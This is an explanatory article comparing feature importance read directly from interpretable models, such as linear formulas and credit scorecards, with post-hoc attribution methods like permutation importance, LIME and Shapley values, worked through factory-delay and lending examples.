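# Reading feature importance from a model's structure, compared with post-hoc attribution

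## Two ways to find out which inputs matter to a model

Feature importance measures how much an input variable, or feature, matters to a predictive model or to the thing the model predicts. A feature might be a patient's age in a medical risk score, or the share of machines that are free in a factory scheduling program. Analysts use importance scores to audit lending models, debug forecasts and choose genes to test in the laboratory. If people can follow the model's structure, analysts can read a feature's importance from it. Otherwise, they can run the model many times on altered inputs and see how the output changes.

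*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) shows the appeal of reading feature importance from a model's structure. It presents ProRL, a method that searches for short programs to run a job shop, a plant where each job has to pass through a series of machines. At each step, the program picks one of several standard dispatching rules, such as taking the shortest operation first. Its conditions are weighted sums of a few features, including the share of free machines. Such a program is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of a task. Many competing schedulers use neural networks as policies, and explaining a network's choices usually requires running it again. Hu and colleagues write that ProRL's programs support importance analysis "without additional policy execution", because a person can inspect the features' contributions in the program itself.

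One way to find out which inputs matter to a model is direct reading, which means judging a feature's importance from the model's written structure without running it on any input. This requires a white-box model, one whose full computation is in a form that a person can read, such as a weighted sum or a small decision tree. The other way is post-hoc attribution, which scores the features after training by changing inputs and observing the output, taking gradients of the output, or fitting a simpler model to the outputs.

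Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, made much the same distinction between "model-based" and "post hoc" interpretation. They also defined predictive accuracy as how well a model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy as how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation of a readable model has high descriptive accuracy almost by construction. But the model may still describe the world poorly, and an accurate interpretation will then include its mistakes.

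### Four meanings of "importance"

Much of the trouble with importance comes from the word, which covers several different questions. A model with two features is enough to pull them apart. Suppose that a factory predicts the delay of its next order, in minutes, by the formula

predicted delay = 20 × busy share + 1 × queue length

where the busy share is the fraction of machines at work and the queue length is the number of jobs waiting. In daily use the busy share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.1. The queue averages 30 jobs with a standard deviation of 10. For now the two vary independently of each other. On an average day the formula gives 10 + 30 = 40 minutes.

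**Does the function depend on the feature at all?** *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines a feature as irrelevant to a function f if some other function g, which never receives the feature, gives the same output as f on every possible input. In a linear model, this happens exactly when the feature's coefficient, the number the model multiplies it by, is zero. Both coefficients here are nonzero, so we can tell without using any data that the formula depends on both features.

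**How much does the output vary as the feature varies in use?** The answer depends on the data as well as the function. A typical swing in the busy share moves the prediction by 20 × 0.1 = 2 minutes, and one in the queue moves it by 1 × 10 = 10 minutes, so the busy share has less influence despite its far larger coefficient. The influence can even disappear altogether. The function x1 − x2 depends on both of its features, but its output is always zero if the two always have equal values in practice.

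**Did the feature decide this case?** On a day when 90 per cent of the machines are busy and 32 jobs are waiting, the model predicts 18 + 32 = 50 minutes, ten more than on an average day. The busy share accounts for 20 × 0.4 = 8 of the ten extra minutes and the queue for 2. These amounts, called contributions, are always relative to a reference value, here the feature's average. If the factory sounds an alarm at 45 minutes, an average busy share would have lowered the prediction to 42 and prevented the alarm, whereas an average queue would have lowered it only to 48. So the busy share decided this case, although it matters less than the queue over the year.

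The formula doesn't show whether a feature is associated with the target in the world. If it were applied at a second plant where orders run late only because suppliers do, neither feature would have anything to do with real delays, yet the earlier answers could all stay the same. A feature can also be associated with the target without appearing in the formula. The number of pallets on the floor probably rises and falls with the queue, so a manager could learn something from it about delays in the first plant, but the formula has no term for it.

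In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of association using the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which markers are associated with the disease, which is unconditional association, or whether one marker adds information once the others are known, which is conditional association. Neither implies the other. If the target is a near copy of marker A, and marker B is a noisy copy of A, then B is associated with the target but adds nothing once A is known. If the target is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but the two together predict it perfectly. Ewald and colleagues add that no single importance score can give insight into more than one of these associations.

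Whether an input causes the target in the world is a separate question. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X determines M and M determines the target. Changing X changes the target, so X is a cause, but anyone who already knows M learns nothing more about the target from X. An analyst looking for something to change and an analyst looking for a measurement to drop would therefore be right to rank X quite differently.

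Judged against this list, the claim for ProRL seems sound but narrow. A reader of a linear formula can tell which features it depends on, in which direction, and by how much the output moves per unit. To say how much a feature matters in use, the reader also needs to know how the feature varies. For a scheduling policy, that variation depends partly on the policy itself, since its past choices help to determine how many machines are free now, so the reader needs records from at least one run. Calculating a feature's contribution in a single case requires the data for that case and a reference value, and measuring its association with the target requires data on the target.

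### Permutation importance

Post-hoc methods differ in which of these questions they address, and the delay formula shows how far apart their scores can be. The table gives the scores for the day with a busy share of 0.9 and a queue of 32, except for the two permutation scores, which are averages over all days.

| Score | Busy share | Queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (equal to the coefficient) | 20 | 1 |
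| Permutation importance, squared error | 8 | 200 |
| LIME, four bins | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients from the average day | 8 | 2 |
| Shapley value, independent replacement | 8 | 2 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement, correlation 0.5 | 17.9 | −7.9 |

Permutation importance is the simplest of these to carry out. The analyst measures the model's average error, or loss, on a set of cases with known outcomes, then shuffles one feature's column among the cases, leaves everything else in place, and measures the loss again. The score is the increase:

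importance = loss with the feature shuffled − original loss

Shuffling a feature preserves its overall spread but breaks its connection with the outcome and with the other features. In a linear model, replacing a value with another drawn at random changes the prediction by the coefficient times the difference between the two values. The average square of that change is 2 × coefficient² × variance. If the model's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the feature, the squared-error loss rises by exactly this amount, which is 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8 for the busy share and 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 for the queue. The loss rises 25 times as much for the queue because the queue's typical effect on the prediction is five times as large and the loss squares that effect.

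Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the new error by the original instead of subtracting, and call the ratio "model reliance". A ratio of 1 means no reliance. If the formula's original mean squared error is 25, its reliance on the busy share is 33/25 = 1.32 and its reliance on the queue is 225/25 = 9. The name reflects the fact that the score describes one model. Another model may predict equally well using different features, so Fisher et al. recommend reporting the range of reliance over all the models in a class that predict nearly as well as the best.

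Permutation importance uses real outcomes, but a high score does not show that a feature is associated with the target. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, x1 and x2 are identical copies, the target is unrelated to both, and the model is x1 − x2. The model always predicts zero, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the copies, so the predictions vary and the error rises to 3. The importance of x1 is therefore 2, even though x1 is unrelated to the target and does not affect any prediction the model would make in practice. A feature can also be associated with the target and score zero. A model fitted to squared error predicts the average outcome, so it can ignore a feature that affects only how widely the outcomes vary. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for such scores, describes them as measuring "predictive" importance under a particular intervention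 scheme, rather than statistical dependence in general.

One remedy for the artificial combinations, called conditional feature importance, is to draw the replacement values from cases where the other features have similar values. If the busy share and the queue had bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.5, the scores in the delay formula would fall by a quarter, to 6 and 150. As the correlation approached 1, the scores would approach zero, even though the coefficients stayed the same. Conditional importance measures how much the model relies on information that the other features do not contain.

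Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, retrains the model without the feature. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of records. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the top six features, but in different orders. Neither calculation was wrong. Permutation importance measures how much worse the existing forest predicts when a feature's values are shuffled, while LOCO measures how much worse a new forest predicts when it is trained on only the other features.

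None of these scores has a sign. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, importance scores of this sort don't show whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk, at what values a feature starts to matter, or how features interact. A reader of the delay formula can immediately see whether an input raises or lowers the prediction.

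### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For a neural network, a computer calculates it from the network's internal equations. For a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient, so a post-hoc gradient method returns 20 and 1 on every day of the year, the same numbers a person can read directly from the model's formula.

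Like the coefficient, the gradient depends on the input's units. Measuring the busy share in percentage points instead of as a fraction lowers its gradient from 20 to 0.2, below that of the queue, without changing the predictions. If the function is curved, the gradient also describes it only in the immediate neighbourhood of one input. Raskutti and colleagues applied gradient maps to a small image classifier, using images of handwritten zeros. The gradients nearly vanished on the examples it classified with the most confidence, because the output had levelled off near its maximum. The pixels had produced that high output, but a slight change in any of them no longer made a difference.

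Integrated gradients are a repair for this. The analyst picks a reference input, moves in a straight line from there to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

attribution = (actual value − reference value) × average gradient along the line

In the delay formula the gradient is constant, so with the average day as reference the attributions are 20 × 0.4 = 8 for the busy share and 1 × 2 = 2 for the queue. They add up to the ten-minute difference between this prediction and the average one. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) lists this property, completeness, among the method's advantages. However, the attributions depend heavily on the reference. With an empty, idle factory as the reference, they become 18 and 32, and the queue overtakes the busy share. Both pairs are correct, but the first accounts for the difference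 between today and a typical day, and the second for the difference between today and an idle day.

A feature that the function never uses always gets zero attribution. A feature it does use can also get zero, since positive and negative gradients along the line can cancel.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, dates from 2016 and explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate model, a readable model trained to imitate another. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard software does with tables of continuous numbers:

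1. It cuts the range of each feature into bins, by default four, with equal shares of the training data in each.
2. It generates artificial cases. For each feature it picks a bin at random and then draws a value from a bell curve truncated at the edges of that bin.
3. It runs the model on every artificial case.
4. It records, for each feature, only a 1 if the artificial value lies in the same bin as the value to be explained and a 0 if it does not. Cases with more zeros get less weight, at a rate that depends on a setting called the bandwidth.
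5. It fits a weighted linear model to these ones and zeros, and reports the coefficients.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model being explained is linear, and LIME uses a large sample and a least-squares fit, each LIME score is proportional to the corresponding coefficient, and unused features score zero apart from sampling noise. The factor of proportionality differs between features, because it equals the average of the sampled values in the case's own bin minus their average in the other bins. For example, if the sampled values average 0.37, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.63 in the four bins of the busy share, a busy share of 0.9, which falls into the top bin, scores 20 × (0.63 − 0.457), or about 3.5. If the averages for the queue are 17, 27, 33 and 43, a queue of 32, which falls into the third bin, scores 1 × (33 − 29) = 4.

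LIME thus ranks the queue slightly above the busy share, on a day when the busy share accounted for eight of the ten extra minutes. This happens because LIME bins the values. Its surrogate treats 0.9 only as a value in the top quarter, so a share of 0.65 would get the same score. Scores also stay the same while a value changes within a bin, and can jump when it crosses an edge. In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that a poor choice of parameters can also make LIME miss important features, even when the function is linear.

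### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In attribution, the features are the team members and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, with the features of a case revealed one at a time. The change depends on the order, so it is averaged over all orders. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that estimate this average.

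Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, n for the number of features, and s for the number of features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and four values of v to work out. For the busy day, filling in averages for whatever is unknown:

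- nothing known: 10 + 30 = 40
- busy share known: 18 + 30 = 48
- queue known: 10 + 32 = 42
- both known: 18 + 32 = 50

Revealing the busy share adds 8 if it comes first (40 to 48) and 8 if it comes second (42 to 50), so its Shapley value is 8. The queue's is 2. Order makes no difference here because the formula has no interactions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues report in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this way of filling in gives every feature of a linear model the value coefficient × (actual value − average). Someone with the formula and a list of averages can compute it on paper. Other models take more computation because the number of sets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty, so the software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

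### What to put in place of a missing feature

The calculation above involved an unstated choice about what values to give the unknown features. A model cannot run on only some of its inputs, so v(S) requires these values, and there are two main ways to supply them. Independent replacement draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of what is known. Conditional replacement draws them from cases that resemble the current one in the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for explaining single predictions, that the two agree only when the features are independent.

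Suppose the share of busy machines and the queue length have a correlation of 0.5. Independent replacement still gives the busy share a score of 8 and the queue a score of 2. Under conditional replacement, learning that 90 per cent of the machines are busy raises the expected queue from 30 to 50, so v rises from 40 to 18 + 50 = 68. Learning that the queue is 32 raises the expected busy share only to 51 per cent, so v is 42.2. Averaging over the two orders gives 17.9 for the busy share and −7.9 for the queue. The queue gets a negative score, even though it is longer than average and has a positive coefficient, because 32 jobs is a short queue for such a busy day. This score makes sense as a statement about expectations but is baffling as a description of the formula.

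Conditional replacement can even credit a feature that the model never touches. Janzing and colleagues prove it with the function f(x1, x2) = x1, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal chance and always have the same value. Take a case in which both are 1:

- With nothing known, the expected output is ½.
- With only x2 known, conditional replacement infers that x1 must be 1 too, and the expected output rises to 1.
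- With x1 known, the output is 1 whatever else is known.

When x2 comes first in the order, it is credited with the whole rise of ½, even though the model doesn't use it. When it comes second, it gets no credit. Its Shapley value is therefore ¼, the same as that of x1, the only feature the model uses. Independent replacement leaves the expected output at ½ when only x2 is known, so it gives x2 a value of zero and x1 a value of ½. Using health survey data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional Shapley values gave it credit because it correlates with features that were.

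Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is the right method. They distinguish a property of a person or a factory from the number that someone feeds into the program. A busy shop and a long queue may be causally related in many ways in the world, but inside the program the only causal relation is that the inputs cause the output. To find out what an input does, one therefore sets it by hand and leaves the others as they usually are, which is independent replacement. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditional replacement and used independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right quantity and argue that attempts to improve it made it worse.

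The objection is that independent replacement runs the model on cases that could hardly occur, such as a nearly full shop with almost no queue. A linear formula extrapolates predictably to such cases, but a flexible model that wasn't trained on them may return anything. The average then includes the model's behaviour on inputs it will almost never receive in use.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which is to set the known features by hand and let their real effects follow. This requires some knowledge of what causes what. If busy machines make the queue grow, and that accounts for the whole correlation, the delay formula yields 18 for the busy share and −8 for the queue. If long queues make the managers switch on more machines, it yields 7.9 and 2.1. The two calculations use the same formula, data and case, and differ only in the assumed direction of cause, which can't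 be determined from the formula.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between independent and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set the features to their averages one by one in ranked order. The independent ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, as expected, because changing a feature that the model does not use cannot change its output. In the second, they took gene activity data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to those the model had dropped. A loan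 applicant needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist has little interest in any particular model and can accept credit for a gene with a coefficient of zero if that gene is worth testing in the laboratory.

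## Reading the coefficients of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, usually together with a constant:

output = constant + w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wn × xn

The coefficient w1 is the change in the output when x1 rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. This follows from the formula, so it holds whatever the features' starting values. In the delay formula, 20 × busy share + 1 × queue length, one more waiting job adds one minute to the prediction, whether the queue holds five jobs or fifty.

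One unit of busy share is the full change from an idle factory to one with every machine at work. The formula holds the other features fixed, but in the factory a rise in the busy share may well bring a longer queue.

### Putting coefficients on one scale

Suppose the factory adds a third feature, the distance that parts travel between machines, with a coefficient of 0.05 minutes per metre. If someone records the distance in centimetres instead, the coefficient becomes 0.0005, but every prediction stays the same. Raw coefficients in different units, such as minutes per metre and minutes per job, therefore can't be ranked. The SHAP software includes a function that returns a model's raw coefficients as attributions, but according to its documentation, the function is only for benchmark comparisons and does not meaningfully approximate SHAP values.

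There are three usual repairs:

- typical effect = size of coefficient × standard deviation
- largest effect = size of coefficient × (maximum − minimum)
- contribution = coefficient × (value − reference value)

Switching a feature from metres to centimetres divides its coefficient by 100 and multiplies the other factor by 100, so the product does not change. Each repair requires only the model's formula and summary statistics of the inputs, so the analyst does not have to run the model. Many analysts make the first repair before training by standardising the features (dividing each by its standard deviation), so that the trained model's coefficients are already typical effects.

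The repairs can give different rankings, particularly when one feature is rare. For example, the distance could be replaced with a feature that has a coefficient of 60 and is 1 on days with a power failure, which happens one day in a hundred, and 0 otherwise. Over the year, the busy share ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and the queue from 5 to 60 jobs, both with roughly bell-shaped distributions.

| Feature | Coefficient | × standard deviation | × range | Average size of contribution |
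|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy share | 20 | 2 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Queue length | 1 | 10 | 55 | 8.0 |
| Power failure | 60 | 6.0 | 60 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the average size of each feature's daily contribution over the year, ignoring sign and measured from the feature's average. Chen and colleagues ranked genes in the same way, by the average size of their Shapley values. Power failure comes first by range, second by standard deviation and last by average contribution. A manager planning for the worst day would want the range, and one who wants to know what usually makes the predictions differ would want the average contribution. The standard deviation falls between them because it squares the distances from the average before averaging, which gives more weight to rare, large departures. The range depends on the two most extreme days in the records, so a single day with 200 jobs would raise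 the queue's figure from 55 to 195.

### Why SHAP returns the same numbers

With independent replacement, the Shapley values of the delay formula were the same as its contributions measured from the average. The proof that this holds for every linear model is short. Because independent replacement ignores what is known, the term of each unknown feature averages out to the coefficient times the feature's average:

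v(S) = constant + sum over known features of (w × value) + sum over unknown features of (w × average)

Revealing feature j takes its term out of the second sum and puts it into the first. Nothing else changes, so

v(S with j added) − v(S) = w_j × (value_j − average_j)

The right-hand side does not contain S. Revealing the feature therefore has the same effect whether it comes first, last or in between, and the Shapley value, which averages this effect over all orders, is equal to it:

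φ(j) = w_j × (value_j − average_j)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives this proof for independent features. Chen and colleagues point out that the result also holds for correlated features, as long as the replacement ignores the correlation.

Raw coefficients are a poor substitute for Shapley values. Under this formula, a feature at its average gets a Shapley value of zero, however large its coefficient, and a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative value whenever it is below average.

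Shapley values are not special in this respect. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider any attribution method that meets three conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at a fixed reference input.
- A feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

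If a model has a single term, w_j × x_j, every other feature gets zero by the second condition, and feature j gets the whole difference, w_j × (value − reference), by the first. A linear model is a sum of such terms, so by the third condition each feature's attribution is the amount it gets from its own term. Integrated gradients satisfy all three conditions, so they give the same attributions. Conditional Shapley values can differ because they break the second condition by crediting features that the model does not use.

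Taimeskhanov and Garreau present this as a criticism. They think the conditions are too restrictive because, for a smooth, gently curved model, the conditions force any reasonably stable method to stay close to the gradient times the distance from the reference. For a linear model, though, the result is welcome, because people who accept the three conditions can disagree only about the reference value.

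### The reference value in a credit scorecard

That argument has practical consequences in lending. A credit scorecard is a linear model in which each factor earns points, and the lender refuses applicants whose total is too low. Suppose a refused applicant earned 20 points for utilisation (the share of available credit already in use) and 30 for length of credit history. The maximum is 60 points for utilisation and 50 for history. Applicants who only just passed averaged 25 for utilisation and 45 for history, while all applicants averaged 35 for utilisation and 40 for history.

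| Reference | Points lost on utilisation | Points lost on history | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 40 | 20 | Utilisation |
| Average of those who just passed | 5 | 15 | History |
| Average of all applicants | 15 | 10 | Utilisation |

The subtractions in all three rows are correct, but the maximum is a poor reference for explaining a refusal, because even the applicants who just passed lost 35 points on utilisation. A lender who compared applicants with the maximum would tend to name whichever factor was worth the most points, and could have sent much the same explanation to people it accepted.

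US lenders face this choice when they refuse credit. Regulation B, with which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the principal reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, does not prescribe a method for picking the reasons from a scoring system, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. The lender in the example could therefore put either history or utilisation first. With only two factors it could list both, but a scorecard may have a dozen. The commentary advises that more than four reasons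 are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of reference helps to determine which factors the applicant is told about.

Under the commentary, reasons must also reflect influence on the score. They must relate only to factors that the system actually scored. A conditional Shapley value could break this rule by attributing influence to a factor that correlates with the scored ones but is not on the scorecard. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is not obvious to the applicant, and the CFPB gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The lender need not explain the direction of the effect, and may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

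Recent amendments to the regulation did not change this part. In April 2026 the bureau removed the test for discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The bureau had already withdrawn a separate 2022 circular on refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms in May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*.

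### Log-odds and probability

Many credit and medical models are logistic regressions, which use a linear formula to predict the log-odds of an event. If p is the probability, the odds are p / (1 − p) and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. To get back to the probability, the model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Everything said so far about coefficients applies to the log-odds. A coefficient of 1 means that one more unit of the feature adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.72, whatever the values of the other features. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one applicant's probability from 50 to 73 per cent, but another's from 1.8 to only 4.7 per cent. For small changes, the probability p moves by roughly the coefficient times p(1 − p) per unit. This effect is largest when p is 50 per cent and shrinks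 towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

The Shapley identity fails in the same way. Suppose a reference applicant has log-odds of default of −4, or a probability of 1.8 per cent. Another applicant's missed payments add 3 to that log-odds figure and a short history adds 1, which brings the probability to 50 per cent. In log-odds, the Shapley values are 3 and 1. In probability, missed payments add 25 percentage points if they come first in the order and 45 if they come second. The short history adds 3 points if it comes first and 23 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of about 35 and 13 points. Converting to probability creates an interaction between the two features that is absent from the model's formula for log-odds.

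*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* leans towards log-odds as the more natural scale, because a partial sum of contributions to a probability can fall below 0 or above 1. But it also notes that people find log-odds contributions hard to interpret, and treats the choice of scale as more practical than mathematical.

The SHAP software has an option that averages the outputs as probabilities and then converts the averages into log-odds before computing the explanation. The resulting scores generally do not match the hand calculation. For example, if two equally common applicants have log-odds of 0 and 4, their average log-odds are 2, but their average probability is 74 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. Two analysts can therefore use SHAP correctly on the same logistic model and get different scores.

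### When one input has several coefficients

A linear model takes numeric inputs, so analysts usually turn a category such as machine type into columns of zeros and ones, one for each type, which is called one-hot encoding. If the types are A, B and C, they often leave out the column for A, since a machine that is neither B nor C must be A. Type A is then the reference category, and the coefficients for B and C are differences from it.

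Suppose type B adds 5 minutes compared with A, and type C adds 8. If the analyst leaves out A, the coefficients are 5 for B and 8 for C. If the analyst leaves out C instead, they are −8 for A and −3 for B. The constant changes to match, so the predictions stay the same, but the coefficient for B switches from positive to negative. The omitted category has no coefficient, which is easy to mistake for having no effect.

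Treating the columns as one feature gives figures that do not depend on the coding. The gap between the slowest and fastest types is 8 minutes under either coding. A type's contribution is its difference from the average machine. If half the machines are type A, 30 per cent type B and 20 per cent type C, the average machine is 3.1 minutes slower than a type A machine, so a type B machine contributes 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 minutes. Separate Shapley values for the columns of a type B machine also add up to 1.9, but the split depends on the coding. It is 3.5 for the B column and −1.6 for the C column when A is the reference, and 4 for the A column and −2.1 for the B column when C is the reference.

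Squares and other derived features raise a similar problem. Suppose a revised formula contains the terms

−1 × queue + 0.05 × queue²

Changing the queue length also changes its square, so the coefficient of −1 doesn't mean that a longer queue reduces the delay when the other features stay fixed. One more job changes the delay by about −1 + 0.1 × queue minutes, which is negative below 10 jobs and positive above. At the average of 30 jobs, another one adds about 2 minutes. The coefficient of −1 is the slope at an empty queue, which may never occur.

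Even one squared term can also make the size and sign of a feature's contribution depend on the reference it is measured from. On a day with 32 jobs, the two terms add up to 19.2 minutes. At the average queue of 30 they add up to 15, so measured from an average queue, today's queue contributes 4.2 minutes. But the average of the two terms over all days is 20, because the square rises more steeply on long-queue days than it falls on short-queue ones. Measured from this average, as a Shapley value with independent replacement would be, the same queue contributes −0.8 minutes. In a purely linear model, the output at the average input equals the average output, so both references give the same contribution.

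### Shrinkage

Regularisation is a way of training that penalises large coefficients, which often makes a model predict better on new data. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated and the model minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of λ times that sum, each coefficient is

ridge coefficient = ordinary coefficient × variance / (variance + λ)

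The ordinary coefficient is the one that training without a penalty would give. In the two-feature delay model, the busy share has a variance of 0.01 and the queue a variance of 100. With λ = 0.01, the penalty lowers the busy share's coefficient from 20 to 10 but barely changes the queue's. Recording the busy share in percentage points would raise its variance to 100, and the penalty would then barely shrink its coefficient either.

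Under regularisation, changing a feature's units before training can change the model itself, which is one reason analysts standardise features first. The coefficient of 10 minutes per unit of busy share correctly describes the model, but its small size may reflect the penalty and the unit of measurement more than a weak relation between the busy share and real delays.

The lasso penalises the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A zero means that the model does not use the feature, but the feature may still be a good predictor that the lasso dropped in favour of a similar one. The sparse model in Chen and colleagues' drug-response test was a lasso. They also trained an elastic net, which combines the two penalties. It spread its coefficients over correlated genes, so its coefficients would have given a different list of important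 genes from the same data.

### When the output is a decision

A scorecard's total matters to the applicant only because the lender compares it with a pass mark. Once a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, a feature can have a nonzero coefficient and still make no difference. Take the rule

accept if 1 + 3a − b − c > 0

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. If a = 1, the score is at least 1 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the answer is yes whatever b and c are. Their coefficients still move the score, but they cannot move it far enough. If a = 0, they matter a great deal, since the answer is yes only when both are 0.

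Under a slightly different rule, −1 + 3a − b > 0, the answer is yes exactly when a = 1. Here b always affects the score but never affects the decision. A reader therefore may not be able to tell from the coefficients alone whether a linear classifier depends on a feature. The reader also has to compare them with the threshold and with the values that the inputs can take.

In the case where a = 1, the feature a on its own is a sufficient set, a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give a quick procedure for finding a smallest one. For a case that the model accepts, it goes as follows:

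1. Compute the margin, the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold.
2. For each feature, compute the possible loss, the amount by which the score would fall if that feature took its least favourable value. For a binary feature this is the size of the coefficient if the current value helps, and zero if it already hurts. For a numerical feature it is the size of the coefficient times the distance from the current value to the lowest possible value, or to the highest if the coefficient is negative.
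3. Add up the possible losses and subtract the margin. This gives the shortfall, the distance below the threshold if everything went wrong at once. If it is negative, no change of inputs can reverse the decision, and the smallest sufficient set is empty.
4. Fix features at their current values, starting with the largest possible loss, until the losses prevented add up to more than the shortfall.

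With a = b = c = 1, the margin is 2. The possible losses are 3 for a and 0 for b and c, which are already at their worst values. The shortfall is 3 − 2 = 1, and fixing a prevents a loss of 3, so fixing a is enough. With all three features at 0, the margin is 1 and the possible losses are 0 for a and 1 each for b and c. The shortfall is again 1, but fixing b prevents a loss of exactly 1, which leaves the score at the threshold, not above it, so c must be fixed too. For a refusal, the procedure uses possible gains instead of losses.

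Taking the largest loss first finds a smallest sufficient set. If a smallest sufficient set lacks the feature with the largest possible loss, replacing one of its members with that feature keeps the set the same size and prevents at least as much loss, so the set is still sufficient. Repeating the swap turns any smallest set into the one the procedure finds. The main computation is sorting, which is fast even for thousands of features.

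Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies a probability for each feature and becomes linear when one takes logarithms. It predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations they like. For a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, it predicts "young" with a margin of 2.56. The possible losses for the four stations are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, so the shortfall is 12.26. Station 3's possible loss is 0 because liking it already counts against "young". Stations 1 and 2 together prevent a loss of 12.33, which is just enough to guarantee the prediction.

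For numerical features, whether a feature is sufficient depends on the features' bounds. Suppose that in the example of the factory's 45-minute alarm, the busy share and the queue can both fall to zero. On the day with a busy share of 0.9 and 32 waiting jobs, the prediction is 50 minutes, and neither feature is sufficient alone because the alarm would not have gone off with an empty queue or an idle factory. Yet the busy share seemed decisive when measured from an average day, accounting for 8 of the 10 extra minutes. The results differ because a contribution compares the case with one reference, while a sufficient set must give the same outcome for every possible value of the features left out. With 48 jobs waiting, the queue alone would be sufficient.

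A case can also have many sufficient sets. When a = 0 and b = c = 1, the rule gives a refusal, and the values of a and b alone guarantee it, as do the values of a and c. Marques-Silva and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on 37 datasets. For 94,174 cases, they listed the sufficient sets from which no feature can be dropped, stopping at a million per case. Some cases had only one such set and others reached the limit, with an average of about 29,000 per case. A person given one of these sets has a correct explanation, but a feature missing from it may appear in thousands of others.

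Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that, for models with binary inputs, two such questions can be answered quickly for a linear classifier but are intractable in general for neural networks, assuming standard conjectures about computation. The first is to find a smallest sufficient set, which is also hard for decision trees. The second is to find the fewest inputs one must change to reverse a decision. For a linear classifier, one flips the features with the largest possible losses first. With a = 1 and b = c = 0, the example rule gives a score of 4. Flipping a lowers it to 1, and flipping b as well lowers it to 0, so two changes reverse the decision.

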